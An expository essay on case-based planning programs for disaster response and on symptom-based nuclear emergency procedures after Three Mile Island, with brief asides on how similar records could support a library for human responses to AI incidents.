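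David Leake, Andrew Kinley and David Wilson built DIAL (Disaster response with Introspective Adaptation Learning) to draft a broad initial plan for a relief effort, such as how to assess the damage and move the victims. It took a coded version of a news story about a disaster, retrieved the response plan from a similar disaster, and tried to repair the parts that did not fit.

DIAL sorted the misfits into types. Several concerned roles, the places in a plan that a person or organisation has to fill. The person may be unavailable, such as a police commissioner who is out of town. The role may make no sense in the new setting. For example, a plan for a workplace accident may include notifying the victims' union, but schoolchildren have no union. Or the old plan may call for a rescue without stating who carries it out.

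When a person or organisation in the old plan was unavailable, the program's general rule was to find a substitute. It searched a memory of concepts arranged from general to specific. Suppose the old plan has the Red Cross deliver supplies, and the new disaster is in Turkey, where there is no Red Cross. The search starts at "Red Cross", moves up to "relief organisation", then down to "Red Crescent".

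That search works because the substitute is close to the original. DIAL could also search for substitutes that were less similar. In 1994 a flood threatened Allakaket, Alaska, and DIAL retrieved the plan from a flood in Bainbridge, Georgia, where volunteers had built walls of sandbags. But most of Allakaket's able-bodied residents were away fighting forest fires. DIAL checked what the old plan required of the volunteers and found that they had worked under police authority. It then searched for others under police authority and found prisoners, whom the user accepted.

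The answer is inventive, but it depends heavily on which facts about the volunteers someone had recorded. Police authority was probably a minor detail of the work in Bainbridge. A levee needs enough fit people close by, and a planner using prisoners would also have to find guards and transport. A program that searches by the recorded constraints will give minor and vital ones the same weight. DIAL had a simple check of its own but left the harder judgement to the user.

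DIAL handled another problem more convincingly. The Red Cross had sent supplies by truck after an earthquake in Los Angeles, but after one in Liwa, Indonesia, the roads were impassable. DIAL looked for an earlier case in which lack of access had been the obstacle, found vehicles that could make the trip, and searched for who controlled them. This led quickly to the local military. A search for organisations similar to the Red Cross would have taken a long time to get there, because the two were far apart in the program's memory. The actual relief effort also used a military airlift.

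### Storing the way a substitute was found

When a repair succeeded, DIAL stored the new response plan and, separately, an adaptation case that recorded the type of problem, the kind of change (a substitution, an addition or a deletion) and the search steps that found what to put in. *Case Base Mining for Adaptation Knowledge Acquisition*, by d'Aquin, Badra and colleagues, summarizes this view of adaptation as a transformation plus a memory search.

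The search steps are the important part, because a record that prisoners replaced volunteers helps only if the next town has prisoners. The steps "look at whose authority the missing people were under, then look for others under it" could lead to soldiers or council workers somewhere else. If the stored steps led to nothing suitable, DIAL tried the concepts neighbouring the end point, then went back along the path and tried the neighbours of each earlier point.

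DIAL could not do the same for whole plans. News reports and casebooks for training disaster planners describe what responders did but rarely why, so the program had no reasoning to replay and could only alter the finished plan. It had the full reasoning for its own repairs because it had just carried them out. Prodigy/Analogy, another planner of the period, stored the decisions it made in producing entire plans.

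If DIAL found no acceptable repair, a user could guide the search by hand, and the program stored those steps too. Guiding the 1996 version took considerable knowledge of how its memory was organised, which a relief worker would not have had.

A library for AI incidents could keep similar records. Suppose a playbook names an engineer who can shut a model down, but nobody can reach that engineer, and the team finds that whoever administers the cloud account can do it instead. The administrator's name is useful only to that company, but the way the team found them could help others. The team went from the missing engineer to the account the model runs on, and then to whoever controls that account. Incident reports would have to describe this search as well as the final actions.

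### Choosing the plan that is easiest to repair

Like most such programs, DIAL at first chose the plan from the disaster that looked most like the new one. Leake, Kinley and Wilson warned in *Case-Based Similarity Assessment* (1997) that a program choosing this way may pick a plan it cannot repair, even when the library contains one that is easy to repair. The solution was to rank plans by how much work they would take to repair.

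This changes which differences between disasters count. A planner who has tried to adapt a small-town response to a big city will have found that a large evacuation is hard to arrange, and will give location more weight in the next comparison, even if it seemed unimportant before. Leake, Kinley and Wilson (1996), in *Linking Adaptation and Similarity Learning*, wanted the program to learn in the same way, so that its similarity judgments changed as it got better at repairing plans.

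DIAL made the choice in two stages. A quick comparison of the type of disaster and its main features gave a short list. For each plan on the list, the program identified what would not fit, looked up the most similar past repair for each misfit, and estimated the work:

estimated cost of a plan = sum, over its misfits, of (steps in the past repair × difference between the two situations)

The program measured the difference between the old and new problems by adding up the distances, in its memory of concepts, between the people, places and things involved. If the problems were identical, the difference was zero and the program treated the repair as needing no effort.

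Suppose a chemical spill has two candidate plans (the numbers here are invented). The first comes from a very similar spill and needs one repair, a new way to evacuate the area. The nearest past repair took 40 steps and the difference is 2, so the estimate is 40 × 2, or 80. The second comes from a spill that was contained without evacuating anyone. It needs two repairs, estimated at 10 × 1 and 12 × 3, or 46 in total. DIAL prefers the second plan, although it needs more repairs.

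When Leake and colleagues discuss such a choice, they add the separate condition that crews can contain the spill. The cost in the formula covers only the effort of searching the program's memory, not the cost of carrying out the plan or the danger to people nearby. A plan could be easy to repair because it requires people to do very little.

The estimate is also weakest for new problems. If DIAL had no similar repair on record, the 1996 design used the average effort of repairs for that type of problem, so a task nobody had ever done would look like one of ordinary difficulty. A library for novel incidents would do better to flag the missing record and let a person decide.

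### The trial with 18 disasters

In a tiny first test, DIAL began with six plans, including responses to a flood in Izmir and to bad air in a rural school, and made 30 repairs to produce plans for five new disasters. When it stored plans but not repairs, searches like the one that found the military airlift averaged 548 memory operations, against 80 for simply looking at neighbouring concepts. When it stored repairs as well, the airlift-style searches averaged 59 operations and the simple ones 66. The longest airlift-style search still took 312 operations, against 181 for the simple method.

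In a later, larger trial, DIAL started with five plans and made 118 repairs to produce plans for 18 disasters. *A Case Study of Case-Based CBR* (Leake, Kinley and Wilson; CBR stands for case-based reasoning) compared five versions of the program, which differed in whether DIAL stored its new plans, whether it stored its repairs, and whether it chose plans by ease of repair. *Combining Reasoning Modes, Levels, and Styles through Internal CBR* (Leake and Kinley) reports the average computer time per repair.

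| What the program learned | Seconds per repair |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 |
| New plans only | 4.3 |
| Repairs only | 3.0 |
| New plans and repairs | 3.2 |
| New plans and repairs, choosing plans by ease of repair | 2.2 |

Storing repairs cut the time by a third, while storing new plans cut it by about 4%. DIAL also failed to find a satisfactory plan for fewer disasters when it stored only repairs. This is the most useful result of the trial for someone building a library, since it suggests that a few plans with good notes on how to change them can be worth more than a larger collection.

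The program was slightly slower when it stored new plans as well as repairs, taking 3.2 seconds instead of 3.0. Leake and Kinley write that the combination was slower than either kind of learning alone, but by their figures it was faster than learning only plans. Leake and colleagues explain the slowdown by saying that the stored repairs were learned with the five original plans. A newly added plan might look like the best match, but the stored repairs came from other plans and fitted it less well.

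Choosing by ease of repair removed this conflict and brought the time per repair down to 2.2 seconds. But judging ease of repair also takes time, and the total time per disaster was about the same as with stored repairs alone. The full version also solved slightly more disasters than any other version.

The differences in speed would hardly matter to a relief agency, which can wait a few seconds. The share of disasters solved matters more, because people have to work out a plan themselves whenever the program fails. Kinley (2001), in *Learning to Improve Case Adaptation*, accordingly judged the program by efficiency and by usefulness, defined as the ability to produce acceptable plans. However, a plan that a user at a desk finds acceptable may not help in a flood.

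About a fifth of the stored repairs were never used again in a sample run. The number of new repairs per disaster also fell quickly, so most of the benefit came early. Stored repairs pile up faster than plans do, at about six or seven per disaster in this trial, and each one adds to the search time. Leake and colleagues suggested deleting the unused ones, or storing no more once the program had enough. Deleting them is risky in a library for rare emergencies, because a repair that went unused in 18 disasters may be the only one that fits the nineteenth.

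These results come from 18 disasters in a single domain, and Leake and colleagues called for tests in other domains and on larger sets of problems. With so few disasters, a gap of 0.2 seconds may be chance. The gap between 4.5 and 3.0 seconds is less likely to be chance, and the smaller test had found a difference in the same direction.

### Repairs for a situation that is new to the library

DIAL learned a repair from a single example. Later researchers tried to extract general rules by comparing many cases with each other. D'Aquin and colleagues' program for breast cancer treatment compared every case with every other, looking for differences in treatment that regularly went with differences between patients. Its 650 or so cases gave some 420,000 ordered pairs, whereas DIAL's five starting plans would have given 20. An expert then had to correct and explain each rule.

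There are enough public records of AI incidents for such comparisons, but they contain so little information about responses that half of each pair would be missing. For now, learning from single well-documented repairs looks more realistic for an AI incident library.

In a later dissertation, *Robust Adaptation, Machine Learning Driven Adaptation, and Their Implications in Case-Based Reasoning*, Ye writes that single repairs tend to fail when a problem is new to the library and the old solution needs extensive change. Ye therefore applied several repairs in sequence. In Allakaket, for instance, a planner who replaced the volunteers with soldiers might next have to replace the police as their supervisors and then add a flight to bring the soldiers in. Each repair builds on the previous one, so an early mistake can spoil all the later repairs.

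DIAL also started from one plan at a time. If one old flood response had the better evacuation and another had the better shelters, the program had to choose one and repair its weaker parts. Leake and colleagues noted in 1996 that different plans may each contain useful parts of a solution, but left combining them to future research.

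## Prodigy/Analogy and its successors: joining several stored plans

Suppose a cracked water main is flooding a street while a building on the same street burns. A library may hold a plan segment for each problem but no case that covers both. DIAL would have to pick one plan and repair it until it also dealt with the other problem. From the early 1990s, researchers built planning programs that could retrieve both segments and join them. These programs are general-purpose and work out plans from a list of possible actions that someone supplies, each with its preconditions and effects.

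### A flood and a fire on the same street

The table describes the main step of each segment in this invented example. The cracked main still has enough pressure to supply the hydrants.

| Step | Must be true before | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the valve (flood segment) | A crew is at the valve. | No water escapes from the main. | The main has pressure. |
| Spray from the hydrant (fire segment) | An engine is at the hydrant. The main has pressure. | The fire is out. | Nothing |

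Each segment works alone. If the crew closes the valve first, the main loses pressure and the engine cannot spray, so the joined plan fails. If the engine sprays first, the crew can close the valve once the fire is out, and the plan achieves both goals.

A program can find this conflict without trying every order. Hanks and Weld, in *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, describe SPA (systematic plan adaptor), a planner that records a link whenever one step relies on a condition. The link runs from whatever makes the condition true to the step that needs it. Here it runs from the starting situation, in which the main has pressure, to the spraying. Closing the valve threatens the link because it could happen between those two points and remove the pressure. A planner can protect a link by moving the threatening step before the link starts or after it ends. Nothing can come before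 the starting situation, so the crew has to close the valve after the spraying.

If the water will reach an electrical substation in 20 minutes and the fire will take an hour to put out, closing the valve and putting out the fire won't work in either order. Reopening the valve would restore the pressure but also the flood. The planner has to replace a step instead, for example by supplying the engine from a tanker truck so that the spraying no longer needs the main. The new step has its own precondition, that a tanker can get down the street, and the flood may already have made that impossible.

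### Changing an old plan or replaying old decisions

One of two ways a program can reuse a plan is transformational reuse, which changes the finished plan. CHEF, the first case-based planner, did this with Chinese recipes. For example, it used a rule that raspberries can replace strawberries to turn a strawberry soufflé into a raspberry one. When a dish failed, CHEF worked out why, looked up a repair and stored the repaired recipe so that it could anticipate the same failure later, according to *Case-based planning* (Cox, Muñoz-Avila and Bergmann, 2006).

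CHEF's rules applied only to cooking. SPA also changes finished plans, but its rules are general. It records why each step is in the plan, so it can remove steps that no longer serve a purpose and add steps to satisfy unmet conditions. Hanks and Weld prove that SPA will eventually find a correct plan if one exists, however unsuitable the old plan it starts from. They treat planning from scratch as the special case with no old plan to change.

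In derivational reuse, a planner goes back to the decisions that produced a stored plan and makes them again in the new situation. Prodigy/Analogy, which Manuela Veloso developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is the best-known example. It also records choices that failed. In an illustration by Muñoz-Avila and Cox, a program planning a journey tried to have the passenger board a plane at a subway station, and dropped that option because no plane can get there. On the next journey, it checks whether a plane is already at the subway station and, if not, skips that line of search.

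In the flooded street example, the finished plan from an old fire would contain only the step of connecting to the hydrant. A record of the planner's decisions might add that it considered a tanker and rejected it because the main had pressure and the hydrant was closer. When the crew has to shut the main, that reason no longer holds, and the program can identify which choice to reconsider.

Replaying decisions requires a record of them. Muñoz-Avila and Cox recommend replay when most old plans need extensive changes and the reasons for each decision are easy to save. If only the finished plan was saved, as with the relief efforts in DIAL's library, changing that plan is the only option.

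### Three merging strategies

Prodigy/Analogy divides each plan it has made into independent parts and stores each part as a case, indexed by the goals that interact in it. For a new problem, it retrieves a set of cases that together cover the goals. It then follows these cases decision by decision, checking whether the reason for each decision still holds. If a step's precondition is not yet true, the program suspends that case and plans the missing steps, possibly using another case. If a step's purpose is already met, the program skips the step.

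With several cases to follow, the program also needs a rule for switching between them. Muñoz-Avila and Cox describe three strategies that Veloso set out in 1997:

- One case after another, in the order of retrieval. If the flood case comes first, the program closes the valve and discovers the problem only when it reaches the hydrant.
- Interleaving by order. The program starts with any case and follows it until the order of the steps begins to matter. It then compares the steps of the current plan with those of the other cases. In the example, it can leave the flood case before the valve step, follow the fire case to the end, and come back.
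- Interleaving by choice and order. The program also considers which actions the cases use. If the retrieved set includes a rural fire that a crew fought from a tanker, the program can follow that case when the substation rules out waiting.

When the goals do not interact, all three strategies work about equally well.

The published figures come from an earlier, cruder method, in which the program picked at random which case to follow next. In *Planning for Complex Tasks*, Veloso also considered following the cases one at a time, which finds conflicts very late, and taking one step from each in turn, which can find them early, but only if the cases start in the right order. Veloso chose random selection partly because of these drawbacks and partly because the resulting surprises would give the program more to learn from.

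The test used 1,000 delivery problems with up to 20 goals each. Prodigy/Analogy solved all of them within 350 seconds each, while the same planner without stored cases solved 458. On those 458, Prodigy/Analogy was 3.6 times faster overall, and its plans were as short or shorter for 83% of the problems. Over all 1,000 problems, Veloso reports a speed-up of 5.3, but this figure depends on the time limit. The planner without cases used about 211,000 seconds, of which about 190,000 come from counting its 542 failures at 350 seconds each. The times also seem to exclude searching the library for cases.

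### Learning from merges that fail

A library that stored every combination of goals would soon become unmanageable. Ihrig and Kambhampati's *Storing and Indexing Plan Derivations through Explanation-based Analysis of Retrieval Failures* describes a planner, DerSNLP+EBL, that avoids this by storing one small case per goal and adding a case for several goals only when the small ones fail to merge.

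The program replays every old decision that still applies before adding anything new. If there is no way to complete the resulting plan, the old decisions are at fault. The program traces each failed attempt to the features of the new problem that caused it. In one example, the stored plan is to fly a plane along a route to deliver a package. The new problem has another package for the same destination, and the merge fails because that package is not on the route.

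The program then abandons the old decisions and searches for a plan that works. It keeps only the part of this plan that covers the conflicting goals and stores it beneath the failed case, along with the reason for the failure. When the same conditions recur, the program retrieves the repair instead of the failed case.

DerSNLP+EBL does not store a new case just because the steps are in an awkward order. It can combine two plans and order their steps afterwards, so it would solve the simple version of the flooded street with the cases it already has. The substation version would probably lead it to store a new case that covers both stopping the flood and fighting the fire with a tanker. If the full plan had also included shelter for the residents, that part would stay in its own case because it doesn't conflict with the others.

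This can greatly reduce storage. If one goal conflicts with each of 20 others, and those 20 do not conflict among themselves, the program stores at most 41 cases. Storing every combination of three of the 21 goals would take 1,330.

Ihrig and Kambhampati trained the planner on random delivery problems in six cities, then gave it 30 new problems of each size, with a limit of 500 seconds each. The table shows the share it solved.

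| Goals per problem | From scratch | After 20 training problems | After 120 training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| 3 | 53% | 87% | 100% |
| 4 | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 70% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 50% | 93% |

Reuse made little difference on the smallest problems, which the planner could solve anyway. Much of the benefit came from the first 20 training problems, and the library grew more slowly as training went on. The library built from six-city problems also helped with 15-city problems, none of which the planner could solve from scratch in the time allowed.

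A smaller trial isolated the effect of the failure notes. On 30 problems with four goals each, the planner took 32 seconds in total when it used the notes, 916 seconds when it chose cases by similarity alone, and 2,967 seconds when it planned from scratch. The trial overstates the benefit of the notes because it used only cases that had already failed at least once, in a version of the domain where planes could not visit an airport twice.

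Merging can also produce duplicate steps, because two cases may each send the plane to the same airport. DerSNLP+EBL therefore skips a step if something already in the plan could achieve the same effect. This shortened the average plan from seven steps to six, though planning took slightly longer. Emergency planners would want the same check, since two segments may both include a visit from the town's only ambulance crew when one would be enough.

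According to Ihrig and Kambhampati, DerSNLP+EBL can work from more than one case, although Muñoz-Avila and Cox write that every system except Prodigy/Analogy works from a single best case. OAKPLAN later merged cases too.

### How OAKPLAN matches and merges

To reuse a plan, a program has to decide which object in the new problem takes the place of each object in the old one, for instance which of today's fire engines does the job of the engine in the record. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013) describes a program that draws each problem as a graph, in which the objects are points and the facts about them are labelled arrows. It then looks for the pairing of objects that makes the two graphs overlap most:

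similarity = (goals in common + starting facts in common) ÷ (goals of the new problem + starting facts the old plan needs)

Suppose the new problem has two goals, stopping the flood and putting out the fire. The old fire plan achieves only the second, and it requires an engine at the hydrant, pressure in the main and a clear road. If all three conditions hold, the similarity is (1 + 3) ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.8. If the main is already shut, there is no pressure and the similarity falls to (1 + 2) ÷ 5 = 0.6. Like HICAP's score, the formula gives a mismatch that would make the plan fail no more weight than a trivial one.

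OAKPLAN makes up for this with a second check. It simulates the best-matching plans in the new situation and estimates how many extra actions each would need, and how many an empty plan would need. If no stored plan seems to need fewer than the empty plan, it plans from scratch. Finding the exact best pairing of objects is a very hard computing problem, so OAKPLAN uses a quick screening and then an approximate match.

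To merge plans, OAKPLAN starts with the stored plan that seems to need the least work. It lists the goals and preconditions that this plan leaves unmet, then looks for a stored segment that would meet one of them and reduce the estimated remaining work. It tries the segment at the earliest and latest points where it could help, keeps the better version, and repeats until no segment improves the plan. A conventional planner fills any remaining gaps. When OAKPLAN stores a finished plan, it also stores the parts that achieve single goals or groups of related goals. It ignores parts with fewer than five actions, which would overfill the library, and parts with more than 200, which are hard to merge.

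The test involved planning routes through an online science course for classes of 10 to 90 fictitious students, with changes such as broken equipment or absent students. It had 100 problems, each with a ten-minute limit.

| Program | Library | Problems solved | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAKPLAN without merging | Plans for all nine class sizes | 100 | 16.3 |
| OAKPLAN with merging | Plans for all nine class sizes | 100 | 30.7 |
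| OAKPLAN without merging | Plan for 10 students only | 50 | 13.8 |
| OAKPLAN with merging | Plan for 10 students only | 100 | 40.3 |
| SGPLAN6 (plans from scratch) | None | 100 | 15.7 |
| LPG (plans from scratch) | None | 66 | 67.5 |

By these figures, merging took almost twice as long, though the report calls it slightly slower. With the full library, SGPLAN6 was faster than OAKPLAN with or without merging. Only one version of OAKPLAN solved everything in less time than SGPLAN6, at 13.5 seconds. It didn't use merging, and it started with the plan for ten students and added the plan for each larger class as the test went on. Merging did better when the library was poor. With only a plan for ten students, OAKPLAN solved all of the problems with merging and half without it. This test is probably the closest of these to a novel incident, where no stored plan fits as a whole but some parts of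 one do.

The final plans also differed little from the ones OAKPLAN retrieved, by about two actions with merging and 19 without. The figures are not quite comparable, because with merging the starting point is already a plan assembled from segments. Still, *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* argues that teachers and students prefer routes close to familiar ones, and a crew that has drilled a procedure would surely also prefer a plan close to it.

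### Whether reuse saves work

Theoretical work mostly suggests that reuse does not make planning easier in general. In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) compared the two in the worst case (the hardest problems of a given size) and found no provable gain from reuse. Reuse can be strictly harder than planning from scratch if the planner must also keep as much of the old plan as possible. An ordinary planner can stop at any plan that works, but this one must also make sure that no other working plan keeps more of the old one.

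The usual reply is that many programs do not have to keep the old plan. A program that replays decisions uses the old record to choose among options it would have had anyway, and can depart from that record at any point. Cox and colleagues credit Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau with showing in 2002 that Nebel and Koehler's stricter result therefore does not apply to replay. In the worst case, replay is as hard as planning from scratch, but no harder.

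That answers the theorem, but responders do often want to keep the old plan. Liberatore's *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* gives an example where this is reasonable because someone has already scheduled the old plan's actions and cancelling them costs extra. An emergency service with crews on the road and equipment in place is in this position. Finding the smallest workable change may be the harder problem, and the service may have to settle for a plan that merely works.

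Liberatore also dropped the requirement and treated the old plan as a hint that the planner may ignore. Planning with a hint is still as hard in the worst case as planning without one, even when the old and new problems differ in a single fact. The proof adds a button to an arbitrary planning problem. In the old situation, pressing the button achieves every goal, so the stored plan has one step. In the new situation, the button does not work and no action can fix it. The stored plan is then useless, and the planner must solve the original problem, which can be as hard as any planning problem. A variation of the proof makes pressing the button the only possible plan in the old situation, so choosing a better plan to store would not have helped.

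Storing more than the plan can help if the new problem differs from the old one in only a few facts. If the starting situation has 100 facts and at most two of them change, there are 5,050 possible variants, and a library could in principle hold the answer to each. The theorem guarantees only that such a library exists, and someone would still have to solve all 5,050 problems beforehand. Once any number of facts may change, no library of reasonable size makes every problem easy to solve, unless a widely believed assumption of complexity theory is false.

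The theorems cover worst cases, which need not be typical. Muñoz-Avila and Cox report that in every experiment they knew of, replay was significantly faster on average than planning from scratch, and that a later transformational program showed similar gains. Hanks and Weld also found a consistent speed-up for SPA, but only on certain simple and regular kinds of problem. These measurements are consistent with the theorems, since most of the experimental problems resembled problems in the library. In the main DerSNLP+EBL trial, for example, one procedure generated both the training and the test problems. Reuse can also be slower than a good planner working from scratch, as OAKPLAN's merging shows.

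### Responders without a complete model

SPA, Prodigy/Analogy, DerSNLP+EBL and OAKPLAN all need a complete list of actions and their effects. Responders don't have one, and people dealing with a failed AI system are further from having one than firefighters are.

The measured speed-ups therefore don't carry over to AI incidents, since they reflect only the searching that reuse saves. A stored segment could help a team with no reliable rules to plan from by much more than a factor of 3.6, or do harm if it is wrong. OAKPLAN's result with the small library is more relevant because it concerns how much a few segments can cover, but it too relied on a planner that had a full description of every action and could work out the missing steps.

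Liberatore's magic button applies to AI incidents better than the other theoretical results do. Responders can see without a complete model that a single dead switch or missing password can ruin a plan from a nearly identical incident. Before using a segment, they should check the facts it depended on, however similar the two incidents look. As a practical counterpart to the 5,050 variants, planners can work out in advance what to do if one or two of the most important facts change, but only for facts someone has thought to list.

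The check for threatened links is useful to people too, but it works only for effects that someone wrote down. If the flood segment does not list the loss of pressure from closing the valve, the joined plan looks sound even though the hose will run dry. A library for AI incidents could have the same problem. One segment might be for resetting a misbehaving agent, and another for investigating what the agent did. If the reset wipes the agent's working memory, the investigators have to copy that memory first, but they will know this only if the reset segment lists the loss among its effects. People who write segments should therefore record both what each step achieves and what it destroys or uses up.

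Failure notes also carry over, in a weaker form. DerSNLP+EBL can search every way of completing a plan and, unless it reaches its plan-length limit, prove which goals were in conflict. Responders see one failure and have to guess the cause. Their situation is closer to that of CHEF, which learned from dishes that went wrong, but CHEF had a cooking simulator to explain each failure. After a real incident, a reviewer may blame the shut main when the trouble was a frozen hydrant, and the note would then steer later teams away from a segment that works. It is safer to record the circumstances of the failure next to the suspected cause, so that reviewers can correct the note after a later incident.

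## Reactor procedures after Three Mile Island: matching symptoms instead of events

The planning programs of the 1990s all need a description of the problem before they can search for a plan. In a reactor accident, that description can be the hardest thing to get right. Before 1979, American nuclear plants organized their emergency procedures by event, so operators had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure. At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, the operators misidentified the accident. The industry then wrote procedures that operators choose by symptom, meaning by what the instruments read, whatever the cause.

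### A leak that looked like too much water

In a reactor of the Three Mile Island type, water carries heat away from the core at 500 to 600°F, and high pressure keeps it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, maintains that pressure. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), operators learned to watch the water level in this tank and to treat a high level as a sign that there was enough water.

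On 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators, which draw heat from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer opened and then stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

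*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, a timeline by the local citizens' group TMIA, describes the first minutes. The steam generators boiled dry after about a minute and 45 seconds because their emergency water lines were blocked. The coolant heated and expanded, which raised the level in the pressurizer. At two minutes the pressure dropped sharply, and two emergency pumps started automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The pressurizer level kept rising, so the operators concluded that the system had plenty of water and cut the pumps back.

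Operators expected a leak to lower the pressure and the water level. This leak was at the top of the pressurizer, and escaping steam drew water up towards it while the rest of the system emptied. The plant had a procedure for a stuck relief valve, but the procedure did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve behind the first.

The accident also had close precedents. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and a 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had foreshadowed much of what happened. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the company warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but nobody passed the warning on to them, and their procedures did not include the lessons from these earlier incidents.

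The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause, because many factors had contributed to the operators' confusion.

### Functions to protect, whatever the cause

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out its new requirements in NUREG-0737 (1980) and its guidance on writing emergency procedures in NUREG-0899 (1982). Plants had to analyse accidents in which several things fail at once and write procedures that operators could follow without diagnosing the specific event. Groups of utilities with the same make of reactor drafted common guidelines, which each plant then adapted.

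One early draft combined the two approaches. The title of the Westinghouse Owners Group's *Instructions to Mitigate Inadequate Core Cooling* limited it to a loss of coolant in which all the high-pressure injection pumps had also failed. But the first symptom it listed was a reading above 1,200°F on five thermocouples (temperature sensors above the core). Later versions kept that symptom but were no longer limited to that accident.

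*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985), written for a plant in Alabama, presents the finished scheme. The scheme starts from the physical barriers that keep radioactive material from escaping: the fuel and its metal cladding, the cooling system, and the containment building. Six functions protect these barriers.

| Priority | Function | What it means | Main readings |
|---|---|---|---|
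| 1 | Subcriticality | The chain reaction stays stopped. | Neutron detectors |
| 2 | Core cooling | Enough coolant reaches the fuel. | Core exit temperature, coolant pressure |
| 3 | Heat sink | The steam generators can carry the heat away. | Steam generator level and pressure, feedwater flow |
| 4 | Integrity | The reactor vessel does not crack from cold or pressure. | Coolant pressure and temperature |
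| 5 | Containment | The building holds. | Pressure, radiation and water level in the building |
| 6 | Inventory | The amount of coolant is within its normal range. | Pressurizer level, temperature at the top of the vessel |

The reading that misled the operators at Three Mile Island is now used to check the lowest-priority function, and the check on core cooling does not use it.

Each function has a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about instrument readings. Every path through the tree ends in a colour. Red means the function is in jeopardy, orange that it is severely challenged, yellow that it is not fully satisfied, and green that it is satisfied. Every ending except green names a procedure for restoring the function. Operators deal with reds first, then oranges, then yellows, following the order of the table within each colour. A red for containment therefore comes before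 an orange for core cooling, but after a red for core cooling.

The colours also determine when to abandon the current plan. If the crew finds a red, it stops and immediately starts restoring that function. If it finds an orange, it first checks the remaining trees in case one of them is red. If it finds a yellow, the operators choose whether to leave the current plan. If a more urgent problem appears during a restoration, the crew switches to that problem.

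A status tree always leads to exactly one ending, however strange the accident, whereas DIAL's similarity search could find no acceptable plan in its library. The restoration procedure may still fail. Someone also has to decide beforehand which functions matter and in what order, and operators of AI systems would have to do this for their own systems.

Farley kept its event procedures. Crews still try to identify the accident and follow the procedure for it while monitoring the trees. The trees are a last line of defence for combinations of failures that the event procedures do not cover. Point Lepreau, a Canadian plant, has a similar arrangement. In *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues describe one track for upsets whose cause the operators recognise and a second that operators enter when critical readings go out of range.

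### Core cooling, from sign to fallback

The first question in Farley's core cooling tree is whether the core exit temperature is below 1,200°F (about 650°C). If at least five thermocouples read higher, the result is red. The threshold is five to guard against a few failed sensors that read too high. If fewer than five read above 1,200°F, the next question is whether the coolant is at least 23°F below its boiling point. If it is, the result is green. If it isn't, the result is orange when the core exit temperature is 700°F or more and yellow when it is lower.

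When conditions inside the containment are harsh, the margin rises from 23°F to 189°F in one Farley unit and 223°F in the other. The larger margin allows for larger instrument errors, so the crew acts more cautiously when readings are doubtful.

Salem Generating Station's *Response to Inadequate Core Cooling*, from a plant in New Jersey, shows what follows a red. It has three main groups of actions:

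1. Get emergency water into the reactor. The crew checks the valves and starts all the injection pumps. The low-pressure pumps cannot deliver anything until the reactor's pressure falls to about 300 pounds per square inch, but the crew starts them anyway because the next action lowers the pressure quickly.
2. If the core stays too hot, release steam rapidly from the steam generators. This cools the reactor and brings its pressure down, so that water from the low-pressure pumps and from pressurised tanks can flow in.
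3. If that also fails, start the main coolant pumps to force whatever steam and water is left through the core, and open every vent from the cooling system into the containment.

Between these actions, the crew checks whether the previous one worked. Another plant's version, also titled *Response to Inadequate Core Cooling*, has one column for the expected response and another for what to do if it does not occur, so nobody has to search for a fallback when a step fails. For example, if the core exit temperature is still at or above 700°F, the crew goes back to step 1 if it is falling and moves on if it isn't.

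The later actions can cause damage. Running the main coolant pumps without their normal support systems may wreck them, a risk Salem Generating Station accepts. Releasing steam rapidly can cool the reactor vessel enough to threaten function 4, integrity. A planner like SPA would treat this as one step threatening another and look for a safer order. Farley's priority list settles the conflict in advance in favor of cooling the core, because a core at 1,200°F is already close to damage, while the vessel might not crack.

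### What the simulators show

It is hard to find a direct comparison of similar crews facing the same accidents under both kinds of procedure. Simulator exercises at Paks, a nuclear plant in Hungary, came fairly close. *Upgrade of the Spent Fuel Pool PSA for NPP Paks* (Siklossy, Bareith and colleagues, 2016) describes about 200 exercises from the 1990s, when the plant used event-based procedures, and 96 from after it switched to symptom-based ones in 2003. In the later series, all 24 control room crews went through the same four accidents. But the researchers wanted error rates for the plant's risk model and didn't compare crew performance between the two series.

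The later exercises do show how much the writing of a procedure matters. The team rated every decision point for how well the step was written, how good the control room displays were, and anything else that hindered the crew. Where the displays were good and nothing else hindered the crew, crews made the wrong decision 12.5% of the time at poorly written steps and 0.75% of the time at well-written ones. At fairly well-written steps, the rate of wrong decisions rose from 3.6% to 25% when something strongly hindered the crew. The ratings are the team's own judgements, but a gap that large probably reflects a real effect.

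One of critics' two main worries about symptom-based procedures is that different accidents can produce the same readings. Wood-Leaver and Associates' *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, written for the American regulator, warned that this could lead to ambiguous diagnosis and an ineffective response.

A simulated leak at the Halden reactor project in Norway shows how that can happen. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) describes an accident in which coolant escaped outside the containment at a point that the written procedures could not isolate. Adding water protected core cooling for the time being, but the supply was running down, and the leak could be stopped only if someone went looking for it. Two of the five American crews made no attempt beyond the written steps.

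The other worry is that operators will follow steps without understanding them. The Westinghouse owners more or less intended this. Their description of the guidelines, which Massaiu quotes, defines diagnosis as the process that directs operators to the right guideline, which does not require them to identify the cause. Massaiu found that crews in practice did more than this and usually benefited from it.

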